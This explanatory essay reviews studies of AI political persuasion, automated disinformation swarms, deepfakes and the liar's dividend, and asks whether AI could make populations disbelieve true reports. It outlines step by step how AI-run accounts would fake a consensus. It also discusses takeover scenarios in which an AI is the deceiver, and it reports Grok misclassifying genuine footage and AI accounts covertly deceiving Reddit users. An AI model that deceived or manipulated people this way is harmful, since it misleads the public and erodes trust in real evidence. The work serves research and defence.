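A short warning can reduce how much AI persuades people, at least on political topics. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two trials with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*). Before talking to an AI, some participants read a notice that language models can sound confident while being wrong, may have been prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Without a warning, opinions moved an estimated 8.4 points towards the AI's position. Warnings reduced this shift by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would take added no detectable protection. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warnings seem to have made people wary of the particular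 conversation rather than of AI as a whole. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

A similar warning had much less effect in the *Just the Facts* experiments. When conspiracy believers were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it still reduced their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. The researchers' analysis found it very unlikely that the warning had halved the AI's effect. One possible reason is that these participants learned only about the AI's aim, whereas the notice also raised doubts about its information. Another is that the AI was giving them good evidence on a question of fact, which may persuade people whatever they know about its source. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings could work differently for factual beliefs.

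Neither team tested whether a warning protects people against an AI that makes false factual claims, which is the relevant case for an override. A deceiver has no reason to display a warning, so it would have to come from a developer, a platform or a school. If the deceiver owns the platform, the warning would have to come from a school.

Regular use of AI may offer some protection against its persuasion. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four conspiracy experiments, people who used AI often were harder to persuade than others, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Familiarity and trust therefore seem to have opposite effects, which matters for the argument that an AI will be persuasive because people are used to relying on it. People who use an AI every day won't necessarily believe it about everything.

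### Whether capability will suffice

Defenders of takeover scenarios reply that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome all such limits. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best test of this so far, because it compared many models on the same task. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with language models. The largest model was trained with more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the smallest.

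Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Post-training, the work developers do on a model after the main phase of training, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A prompt to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral appeals or sympathetic listening did worse than either.

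Training aimed at persuasion added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 points for the big developers' own models. It raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. This suggests that persuasive AI will be hard to restrict to a few companies, and that the strongest models had less to gain from the training.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, often the most feared feature of AI persuasion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. The AI had each participant's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine personal details such as age and party. It would have far more information after a year of daily conversations, so the result is better evidence about targeting by demographic profile than about tailoring with that much information.

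Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of the methods they tried would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. In those conditions, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims seemed to be more a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasive power.

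Going from that maximum to the 45 points needed to make a confident person disbelieve a report would take about 18 more tenfold increases in computing power, at 1.59 points each, and no one will build that much. Making more claims wouldn't achieve it either. Starting from 13.9 points and 37 claims, and gaining 2.6 points with each doubling in the number of claims, the AI would need around 150,000 claims in one conversation. A straight-line estimate from the 2025 study, at 0.30 points per claim, gives only about 140. But extra claims probably bring diminishing returns, since 22 claims went with the 15.9-point estimate in 2025 and 37 claims went with 13.9 points in 2026. Reaching 45 points would need some method of persuasion that these experiments didn't find.

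These extrapolations could mislead, because newer models may improve in ways the old trend doesn't capture. On British policy proposals, the 2026 models were no more persuasive than the maximum estimated by the 2025 study. On conspiracy theories, however, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people almost twice as far towards belief as GPT-4o had in an earlier experiment with different participants. The 2026 experiments on policy and donations ended in May, so they don't cover models released since.

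### The case for a ceiling

One argument from evolution is that we should expect AI to surpass us easily at mathematics but only slightly at persuasion. For as long as people have had language, those who could talk others into sharing food or following them into a fight have probably left more descendants. On this view, human persuasion is already close to the limit, while human mathematics is not, because proving theorems gave our ancestors no such advantage.

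The contest with the debaters supports part of this argument. At the same length and pace, the AI was no better than trained humans, which fits the idea that people are already good at choosing words. But the AI won once it could write at its own speed, which let it produce 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour. Our ancestors never had to argue with an opponent that fast. Evolution may have brought human skill close to the limit for a human brain, but a different kind of persuader could exceed that limit.

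Evolution should also have made people hard to persuade, since anyone who could easily be talked out of their food would have gone hungry. This seems to be the stronger half of the argument because it applies no matter who is doing the persuading. But it is incomplete, because people do fall for fraudsters. Our defences presumably suit the tricks our ancestors faced, which did not include persuasion by a patient, friendly machine that is right about nearly everything else.

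A related argument is that persuasion leaves little room for skill. Sceptics place it closer to noughts and crosses, which a genius plays no better than a bright child, than to chess, where there is almost always a stronger player. They point out that hypnotists work on people who want to be hypnotised, that salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts, and that charismatic politicians rarely repeat their success in a different time or place. The 2026 data give this some support. Individuals within each group of human persuaders differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the gap between untrained laypeople and coached champions was only 5 points.

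People who believe in superhuman persuasion argue that a text chat with a stranger is the wrong test. Cult leaders have changed people's values and persuaded them to give up their families and savings through years of attachment, isolation and social pressure. An AI companion could form a long relationship with its user, learn what she wants to hear, and test arguments on a simulation of her before using them. It could also do this with millions of people at once, which no cult leader can. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to test this. But cults recruit only the few people who are susceptible, lose many of them, and usually face a society that becomes suspicious. Influence over a devoted minority would be dangerous, but it is different from making most of a population distrust the news.

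The evidence suggests that in a single written conversation, AI can be more persuasive than the best humans, but well short of persuasive enough to override a population's trust in news and evidence. There is hardly any evidence either way about relationships with AI that last months or years, so the case for a takeover scenario is stronger if it relies on such relationships rather than on eloquence.

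### The distance from these experiments to an override

All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid. They gave an AI several minutes of attention, usually with no one arguing against it. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that it may be harder to turn this ability into influence outside experiments (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*).

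Even if an AI could reach everyone, these experiments mostly measured a different kind of belief from the one an override would have to change. Someone's support for a housing policy can move from 45 to 60 without them rejecting any fact. In the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, participants chose a theory they were unsure about, so they were already partly open to it. An override would have to make people reject a report they would otherwise accept, even though their own newspapers, relatives and senses may be confirming it.

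*Just the Facts* provides the closest measurement of how many people switch from belief to disbelief. In its second experiment, people who thought a conspiracy theory was more likely true than false had one conversation with an AI about it. Afterward, 23% thought it more likely false, compared with 1.5% after a conversation about something else. If an AI could do as well against a true report, and could talk to everyone, that would be more than enough to swing a close referendum. But the AI in this experiment was arguing for the truth and against a belief with little evidence behind it, whereas an AI denying a real flood would have both the truth and the evidence against it.

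Theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001 provide the closest test of AI persuasion about a well-documented event. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the claim that the attacks were an "inside job" was among the easiest to move people on, with an estimated gap of 38.7 points between those who heard the AI argue for it and those who heard it argue against it. That is a large effect, but these participants were already unsure of the official account, and the AI disputed only who had planned the attacks, not whether they happened.

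## From one conversation to a whole population

An AI that shifts opinions by 13.9 points in a conversation would shift a country's opinion by much less, because most people in the country would never have the conversation. Experimenters pay people to listen, but someone trying to influence a population has to find an audience and compete with others to keep its attention.

### A rough estimate

Four quantities determine how far a campaign shifts a population's average opinion:

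average shift = (share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that persists) − effect of opposing messages

Suppose an AI talks once to 10% of a population and is as persuasive as the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested against champion debaters. If nobody argues back, the initial effect of 13.9 points per person reached moves the population's average opinion by 0.10 × 13.9, or about 1.4 points. Ten months later, the effect per person reached has shrunk to 1.9 points, so the average shift is about 0.2 points. The 10% is an assumption, so the table includes other values.

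| Share of the population reached | Average shift at once (points) | Average shift after ten months (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 13.9 | 1.9 |

Even an AI that talked to everyone would fall well short of the 45-point shift it takes to make a confident person disbelieve a report. If it reached only 10% of people, their belief would shift by about 14 points and everyone else's would stay the same. That could decide a close referendum if the AI talked mainly to undecided voters. But if a dam broke above a town, nine in ten residents would believe the warning as much as before.

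Now suppose other people use an equally persuasive AI to argue for the truth with a different 10%. The average shift is then about zero, although a tenth of the population is worse informed and another tenth is better informed. Costello and colleagues found GPT-4o about as effective at arguing for conspiracy theories as against them, so a deceiver has no obvious advantage when both sides reach the same number of people.

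### Repeated contact and word of mouth

The estimate could be too low, because it assumes each person has one conversation and never discusses it with anyone. People who follow the same sources for months might change their views more.

In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with human persuaders. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive video creators from August to December 2024. Participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Their political views and preferences moved left by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 3 to 6 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation were 30. The researchers say this is more than campaign outreach usually achieves, but these participants were no more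 likely to vote.

Creators who seldom mentioned politics had about as much influence as those who talked about little else, so each of their political videos probably had much more influence. Participants also rated these creators as more trustworthy. This fits the argument that people will trust an AI because it has been useful on other subjects. But the experiment also shows how hard it is to get people's attention, since participants who received recommendations but no payment watched only slightly more than they otherwise would have.

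Nobody knows how far the effects of repeated messages add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that one short article or video from a partisan outlet can still affect people's policy views a week later. The first experiment, which began with 7,393 participants, also gave some people a second article, but the researchers concluded that reliably measuring any build-up would take an unrealistically large number of people. In one earlier study they review, a second dose of partisan news added less than the first, and in another it added nothing.

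Word of mouth could multiply the effect. If each person who changes their mind persuades s others on average to the same extent, and each of those persuades s more, the total effect is 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s) times the original, as long as s is below 1. When s is 0.2, the immediate shift of 1.4 points becomes about 1.7, and when s is 0.5 it becomes 2.8. If s reaches 1, the belief keeps spreading until no one is left to convince. For planted falsehoods, s is probably low, because people whom an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post in favour of it.

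A few people have a much higher s than the rest. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, make this point about Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025 and radio is the most widely used source of news. AI-run accounts could reach only a minority directly, but that minority includes journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders, whose posts supply material for radio talk shows. A listener would then hear the claim without clues that might have revealed its origin, and an online correction might never reach her. The share of people who see a false claim online is therefore a poor guide to how many will hear it where radio is the main source of news.

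### What happens in real campaigns

The estimate could also be much too high, since it assumes people would respond to an unwanted message as they do to a conversation they agreed to have. Field experiments on political campaigns give some idea of the difference. A campaign contacts some voters and not others, and researchers compare how the two groups vote.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 such experiments on American elections with nine new ones. In general elections, contact during the last two months shifted the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, which they regard as no effect in practice, and the most optimistic figure they would accept is one in 175. Most of this evidence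 comes from mail, phone calls and home visits, with less on television and online advertising.

Timing made a large difference. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured immediately, the effect averaged 2.1 points, though the interval just includes zero. The effect didn't last. In one study, television advertising moved voters by 5.4 points at first, but by −0.2 when researchers measured again. In another, the effect of mail fell from 3.0 points to −0.7.

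Campaigns did better when the ballot carried no party labels. On ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a proposal, contact shifted votes by an average of 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that near a general election, people already know each candidate's party and have heard both sides' arguments, so one more leaflet gives them no useful new information.

The rival campaign's advertisements don't explain the zero effects, because they reached contacted and uncontacted voters alike and so couldn't have cancelled out a difference between the two groups. This suggests that subtracting one side's effect from the other's, as in the formula above, is too simple. Once people have heard both sides, each new message may itself have less effect.

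None of these campaigns used chatbots, which are probably more persuasive than the methods they did use. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinion about twice as far as professional canvassers did. If it kept that advantage in real campaigns, the effect would be about a quarter of a point in a general election and more than 6 points on a ballot measure, which would give whoever used it a serious political advantage.

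A breaking news story is more like a ballot measure at first, because no party has taken a position on it. A deceiver's best opportunity is probably in those first hours. Later, people hear from several sources, and persuasion works badly against competing information. The exception is when a party's leaders adopt the false story. The party label then helps the deceiver, but the influence comes from politicians people already follow, and AI may have contributed little.

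### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading people by chatbot and by advertisement. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, using models from Anthropic's Claude family. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the human-made videos that other participants had to watch. In the first experiment, both increased the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. These figures are shares of people, unlike the 13.9 points in the estimate above.

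The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of this effect an unskippable YouTube ad would have in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05. At $50 per 1,000 views, a campaign would therefore persuade one voter for every $100 it spent.

A chatbot can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, and each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of those conversations changed a vote, each changed vote cost $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, would have lowered it to $48.

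The comparison that makes chatbots look cheaper heavily favours them, because it assumes that an advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the survey and a chatbot loses none. If the advertisement instead kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median, it would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between about $340 and $530. That probably discounts the chatbot too much, because people who have chosen to chat are paying attention, whereas a viewer can ignore an advertisement. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, so some discount is warranted.

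Finding enough people to talk to would be harder for a campaign than finding the money. If a campaign had to change 4 in every 100 votes in a referendum with 30 million voters, it would need to change 1.2 million. At $48 to $74 per vote changed, this would cost between $58 million and $89 million, which a rich party or a government could afford. But of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73, or fewer than one in 100, had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. The researchers calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 votes, roughly one for every 2,300 adults who saw it.

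Newer models are more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with 19,145 participants and newer models from four companies. On tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbots increased support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement from the earlier research, adjusted for differences between the participants. These effects were immediate, but if they faded at the same rate as before, the cost per persuaded voter might fall by about a third.

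A better model doesn't make strangers more likely to click on an advertisement, though. The owner of a popular chatbot wouldn't need them to. The 2025 paper cites an estimate that 121 million people a day were using the leading chatbots in March of that year, and nobody had to pay them to start a conversation.

### Why more propaganda may achieve little

Sceptics argue that a shortage of propaganda never limited its influence. Someone who reads 20 posts a day won't read more because AI has written another million. There were already more arguments for every popular falsehood than anyone could read, and most people saw few of them.

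*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online influence, supports this view. According to the essay, the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For instance, a message that moves a million readers by 1 point shifts total opinion five times as much as one that moves 20,000 readers by 10 points. A persuasive AI would therefore achieve little without an audience, but someone who controls what a million people see doesn't need an especially persuasive AI.

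A large number of fake accounts might also crowd out real ones. If they wrote 15 of the 20 posts the resident sees, she would hear from only five real people. Whether that can happen depends on how the platform ranks posts and how well it detects fakes.

Another sceptical argument is that people choose their news. Outlets compete for readers by giving them what they want, and rivals have good reason to expose an outlet that invents stories. Disinformation therefore finds most of its audience among people who already distrust mainstream sources. The best-known case, the 2016 Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency aimed at Americans, fits this pattern. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

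Some people who study influence operations reply that the operations often don't aim to change minds. Carl Miller, of the British think tank Demos, says that the operations agree with people, flatter them and then try to use them (CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024)). That may be effective at making angry people angrier, but it is a poor way to bring about an override, because the people most easily recruited this way would have rejected the report anyway.

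Sceptics also point out that people already know how to ignore strangers. Public figures constantly get messages from people who want to win them over, and they learn to reply only to people they know or who come recommended. Many online communities have their own jargon and regular members, so a newcomer with an agenda stands out. If bots became a serious nuisance, platforms could charge for accounts or require proof that a person runs each one. Someone who found out that a friend of a year was a bot would probably turn against whatever it had been promoting.

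These defences have gaps. A fee of $5 a month would ruin a spammer, but a government could run 12,500 accounts for $62,500 a month. Some forums also welcome arguments from strangers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts on *r/ChangeMyView*, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the experiment, reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored them to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from earlier posts. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended, and Reddit then banned the accounts and condemned the researchers. So AI accounts can pass as members of a community for months, at least where debating strangers is normal and the accounts together post only about a dozen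 comments a day.

The last of the sceptics' main arguments is that established institutions will have AI too. Governments, broadcasters and technology companies will generally have better models than fringe propagandists, and they already have larger audiences, so they should win any contest of persuasion. This argument is strongest when a small group is trying to discredit news that most institutions support. It doesn't apply if the deceiver is a government, a technology company or the most capable AI itself.

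Even with better AI, honest institutions might not cancel out a campaign of lies, because their corrections can arrive too late or reach the wrong people. Schroeder and colleagues also note that people countering a malicious campaign can't ethically use impersonation or deception, and that platforms tend to reward outrage over calm explanation.

### How a synthetic consensus would work

AI accounts could influence people without winning arguments, by making it seem that everyone else has already made up their mind. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a common goal. Each account keeps its own identity and memory. The accounts vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same messages on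 a schedule.

In outline, a swarm would produce a synthetic consensus as follows:

1. The accounts appear to belong to unconnected people, because each has a consistent history and its own way of writing.
2. They express the same view in communities that normally disagree, so the view seems to have support on all sides.
3. They like and answer each other's posts, which makes the view look popular and may lead the platform to show it to more people.
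4. Readers treat this agreement as evidence that the view is true, or as a sign that it is the normal thing to think.
5. Some readers repeat the view themselves, and their friends then hear it from someone they know.

The fourth step exploits people's usually sound habit of trusting a claim more when more people report it. Suppose a resident below the dam thinks there is a 1% chance that the evacuation warning is a hoax, or odds of 1 to 99. She then sees a post from someone who claims to live upstream and says the river looks normal. If such a post is twice as likely to appear when the warning is a hoax as when it is real, it should double the odds. Ten independent posts should raise the odds to 1,024 to 99, which makes a hoax about 91% likely. But if one operator wrote all ten, they should count as a single post, and the chance of a hoax is only about 2%.

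One reliable witness can undo most of the damage. If her sister calls from upstream to say that the dam has broken, and such a call is 1,000 times as likely when the warning is true as when it is a hoax, the chance of a hoax drops from 91% to about 1%. A synthetic consensus should therefore work best where people have no such witness. It should also be better at changing what people think their neighbours believe than what they believe about the event itself, because fake accounts imitate other people's opinions. In Granovetter's threshold models, where each person acts only once enough others do, that alone could keep people from acting.

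Schroeder and colleagues present the harms from swarms as conditional and name several possible limits. People might move to smaller groups or rely more on news outlets they can identify. Platforms lose money when users leave, so they have a reason to act, though perhaps only enough to keep people engaged. However, some operators might be happy for the public to discover their fake accounts, because discovery itself spreads distrust.

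### What AI-run accounts have done so far

Most writing about swarms is still forecast. According to a 2026 paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The researchers describe four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate propaganda. At the second, they direct a network of fake personas. At the third, AI agents adjust their own messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers consider speculative, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

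Most of the documented cases appear to be at the lower levels. The paper cites a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI on X, and a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it began using AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility in the campaign's articles. In 2024, Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told CJR that the most common type of AI account on X just echoed other people's posts. She said such accounts can create a "majority illusion", in which a view seems more common than it is. The Zurich accounts were more sophisticated because they argued with real users and tailored their arguments, but there were only 34.

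Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. The people would supply local knowledge, real accounts and their reputations, and the AI would produce messages in volume. Such a campaign would be harder to dismiss as fake because many of the people spreading its messages would be real.

Experiments on AI-made majorities are still too small to show what a swarm could do to public belief. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people discussed a matter of opinion and a matter of fact with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, only one did, and in the third, the agents changed sides one after another. Participants rated their opinion and confidence before and after each of four rounds. The design is close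 to the right one, but with about 42 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect only large differences. A half-hour session with three chat partners is also very different from months of apparent agreement among neighbours.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the share of AI agents in a group from 0 to 75%. It had 127 human participants, but only six were in the condition with the most agents. The groups had to agree on descriptions of abstract figures, so the task had no correct answer, as in Centola and colleagues' face-naming experiment.

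Researchers can simulate far larger populations by having language models play the people, but the models seem to be easier to persuade than real people. In tests reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 tried to change voters' opinions and succeeded with 63.1% of human participants and 93.7% of simulated ones. A swarm that persuaded a simulated town might therefore do much worse in a real one.

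## Getting people to doubt real evidence

A campaign can get a town to ignore a true warning without getting residents to agree on an alternative story. If a dam breaks, one resident may think the footage is AI-generated, another may think it shows a different dam, and a third may think the water authority is running a drill. All three ignore the warning, even though their explanations contradict one another. A campaign that spreads doubt can therefore use any available objection, whereas a synthetic consensus needs many accounts to support the same view.

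### Why doubt may take less than belief

Doubt can also work with a smaller change of mind than disbelief requires. Someone who is 95% sure that her employer committed a crime would have to lose about 45 points of confidence to disbelieve it. But if she will testify only while she is at least 85% sure, losing just over 10 points is enough to stop her. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation with an AI moved opinions on policy by more than that, although it might move a confident belief about a fact less.

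Convincing fakes create some doubt even without a campaign to spread it, because they make every recording weaker evidence. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a minister takes bribes, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a video of him taking one. If the video is 100 times as likely to appear if he is guilty as if he is innocent, the odds rise to 100 to 4, and she should be 96% sure of his guilt. If forgery becomes so easy that the video is only 5 times as likely to appear if he is guilty, the odds rise only to 5 to 4, and she should be 56% sure. Her doubt is reasonable, and the minister can encourage it just by reminding her that forgeries exist.

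A second, independent piece of evidence can restore the voter's confidence. If a bank record is 20 times as likely to turn up when the minister is guilty as when the minister is innocent, the voter's confidence in the minister's guilt returns to 96%. So fakes do the most harm to uncorroborated evidence, such as a single leaked recording. The possibility that one source is fake should not be enough to make people reject a well-attested report.

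People also seldom question news, or anything else they are told, until something makes them suspicious, according to the truth-default theory that communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people spontaneously wondered whether a statement was true less than 10% of the time. But even a slight prompt can make people suspicious, and a politician provides a prompt by calling a recording fake.

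### Denying a story told in text

In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. The existence of convincing fakes makes this benefit easier to gain.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, published the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five surveys with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the surveys, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement that called the story false and misleading. One version of the statement appealed to general uncertainty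 about what is real, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When the story came as text, both denials raised support for the politician, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for blaming opponents. On the question about supporting the politician, the biggest gains were about 7 points on a 0–100 scale. In the first survey, 44% of participants opposed a politician who kept silent, while 32% to 34% opposed one who denied the story. Denials made even supporters of the other party less hostile to the politician.

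The last survey also asked participants directly whether the politician had really made the remark. The answers, rounded to whole numbers, show how much of the effect was doubt:

| The politician's response | Believed the politician said it | Undecided | Did not believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Appeal to uncertainty | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Blaming opponents | 35% | 38% | 28% |

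Belief fell by 8 or 9 percentage points, and more than half of that loss went to "undecided" rather than disbelief. This fits the idea that doubt is easier to produce. But the earlier surveys, which used vaguer questions about belief, found no significant change. A denial may also win support in other ways, such as by making a politician look ready to stand up to the media.

It is less clear that the existence of fakes makes lying much more effective. In the remaining survey, Schiff and colleagues compared an appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial and with an apology. The appeal earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology and the plain denial earned 0.05 more, but the difference between the appeal and the denial could easily be chance. The researchers accept that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than in the past. If so, a politician who says "that was AI" gains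 little more than he would from an ordinary denial.

A correction may also cancel the gain. In one survey, the politician's advantage disappeared among participants who saw a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, although in that survey it had been only 0.08 standard deviations to begin with. The stories were about embarrassing remarks by people who had left politics, and the researchers had removed most clues to which outlet had reported them, so participants were weighing one unsourced story against one denial. Someone denying a dam failure would also have to contradict the water authority, two newspapers and the river gauge readings.

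### Denying a video

In two of the surveys, other participants watched a video of the politician making the remark instead of reading a transcript. Among these participants, the appeal to uncertainty had no detectable effect in either survey. Blaming opponents had no detectable effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the 2022 result might reflect the elections that had just taken place or growing familiarity with deepfakes (recordings that AI has made or altered to show something that never happened). The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two surveys.

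The difference between text and video may come partly from what the politician had to claim. He could deny a text by saying the story was untrue, but to deny a video he had to say that someone had made a deepfake, which is a more specific and perhaps less plausible accusation.

A later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, gave a less reassuring result for video. At the beginning of 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Half then read an invented statement calling the video a deepfake, and the other half read an invented apology.

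Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability from 1 to 7. The politician from Texas scored 4.39 after calling the video fake and 2.97 after apologising, and the one from Connecticut scored 4.07 and 3.01. Across both politicians, the gap was about 1.2 points, or 20 points on a 0–100 scale. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated, by 0.94 points on another seven-point scale.

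These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams compared the lie with different things. Schiff and colleagues compared it with silence, which leaves viewers to judge the video for themselves. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the video is real. The gap they found therefore includes both what politicians gained by lying and what they would have lost by apologizing. In an exploratory analysis, they estimated that only 0.20 of the 1.2 points arose because participants thought the video was manipulated, so most of the politicians' advantage seems to have come from not confessing.

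The apology can't explain everything, though. In their survey on text, Schiff and colleagues also found that lying had an advantage over apologising, but it was only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with roughly one in the German experiment. The two studies asked different questions. Viewers may readily lower their rating of a stranger's competence after he admits to performing badly at work, while their willingness to vote for him depends heavily on party. Slurred speech may also be easier to dismiss than a clearly spoken insult, since slowing down a recording can make a sober person sound drunk.

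Grohmann and colleagues offer two other explanations. Deepfakes had become more realistic and more widely discussed by 2024, so viewers had more reason to suspect a video. Also, participants in the American surveys were somewhat familiar with about half of the clips, which probably made the clips seem truer, because people tend to believe what they have come across before. German viewers were unlikely to know two American state politicians. If familiarity does make a recording more believable, a liar does best to call it fake as soon as it appears, before people become familiar with it.

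Another of the German results suggests that viewers were suspicious before anyone lied to them. One group rated the Texas politician's genuine video after reading an apology in which he accepted it as real. Their average rating for manipulation was 4.09, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. The researchers had defined deepfakes before asking the question, which may have caused some of the suspicion. The sample was also small and mostly students, with an average age of about 30. But if the result holds more widely, a liar may only need to exploit doubts that people already have.

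### Netanyahu's hands

Real-world disputes over genuine footage last longer than an experiment, and they show who doubts it. In March 2026, while the US and Israel were at war with Iran, many X users decided that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that his videos were made with AI. Chowdhury (2026) reconstructed the episode in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* for the fact-checking site BOOM.

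On 12 March, Netanyahu appeared in a video about the war, and a blurry still from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. The fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact quickly explained that the sixth finger was the bulge of his palm. But Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the still did show six fingers and that the footage was AI-generated. On 15 March, Netanyahu's team posted a video in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up his hands. Viewers objected that the coffee didn't move and that stains vanished between shots, and Grok called this video a deepfake as well. When he posted a third video on 16 March, people noticed that a ring was visible in some frames but not others, and a Community Note, a user-written correction that X attaches to posts, called the footage fake.

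Three independent teams of experts examined the café video and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. They attributed the oddities to ordinary causes, such as the phone's portrait mode. Chowdhury concludes that people online had already made up their minds. He wrote this on 20 March, so doubt among the people posting about the video had lasted at least eight days.

Nobody counted those people, and they may have been a small share even of X's users. In Chowdhury's account, the main consequence was that Netanyahu had to keep producing evidence, and each new video gave people more details to object to. Releasing more footage may therefore fail to end a rumour. But the ministers and generals who could have acted on the prime minister's death worked with him and didn't need a video to know whether he was alive, though an Iranian soldier or an Israeli voter had less evidence.

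### The footage of Alex Pretti

On 24 January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. Days later, documentary makers released a video they had filmed on 13 January. In it, Pretti shouts at federal agents and kicks out a taillight on their vehicle, and the agents pull him to the ground before he gets away. *“That’s AI” (It Isn’t)*, a 2026 essay, lists how the footage was confirmed. The BBC's verification unit found a 97% facial recognition match, a spokesperson for Pretti's family identified him, the Associated Press found someone who knew he had told his family about the confrontation, and a lawyer had separately filmed the same incident.

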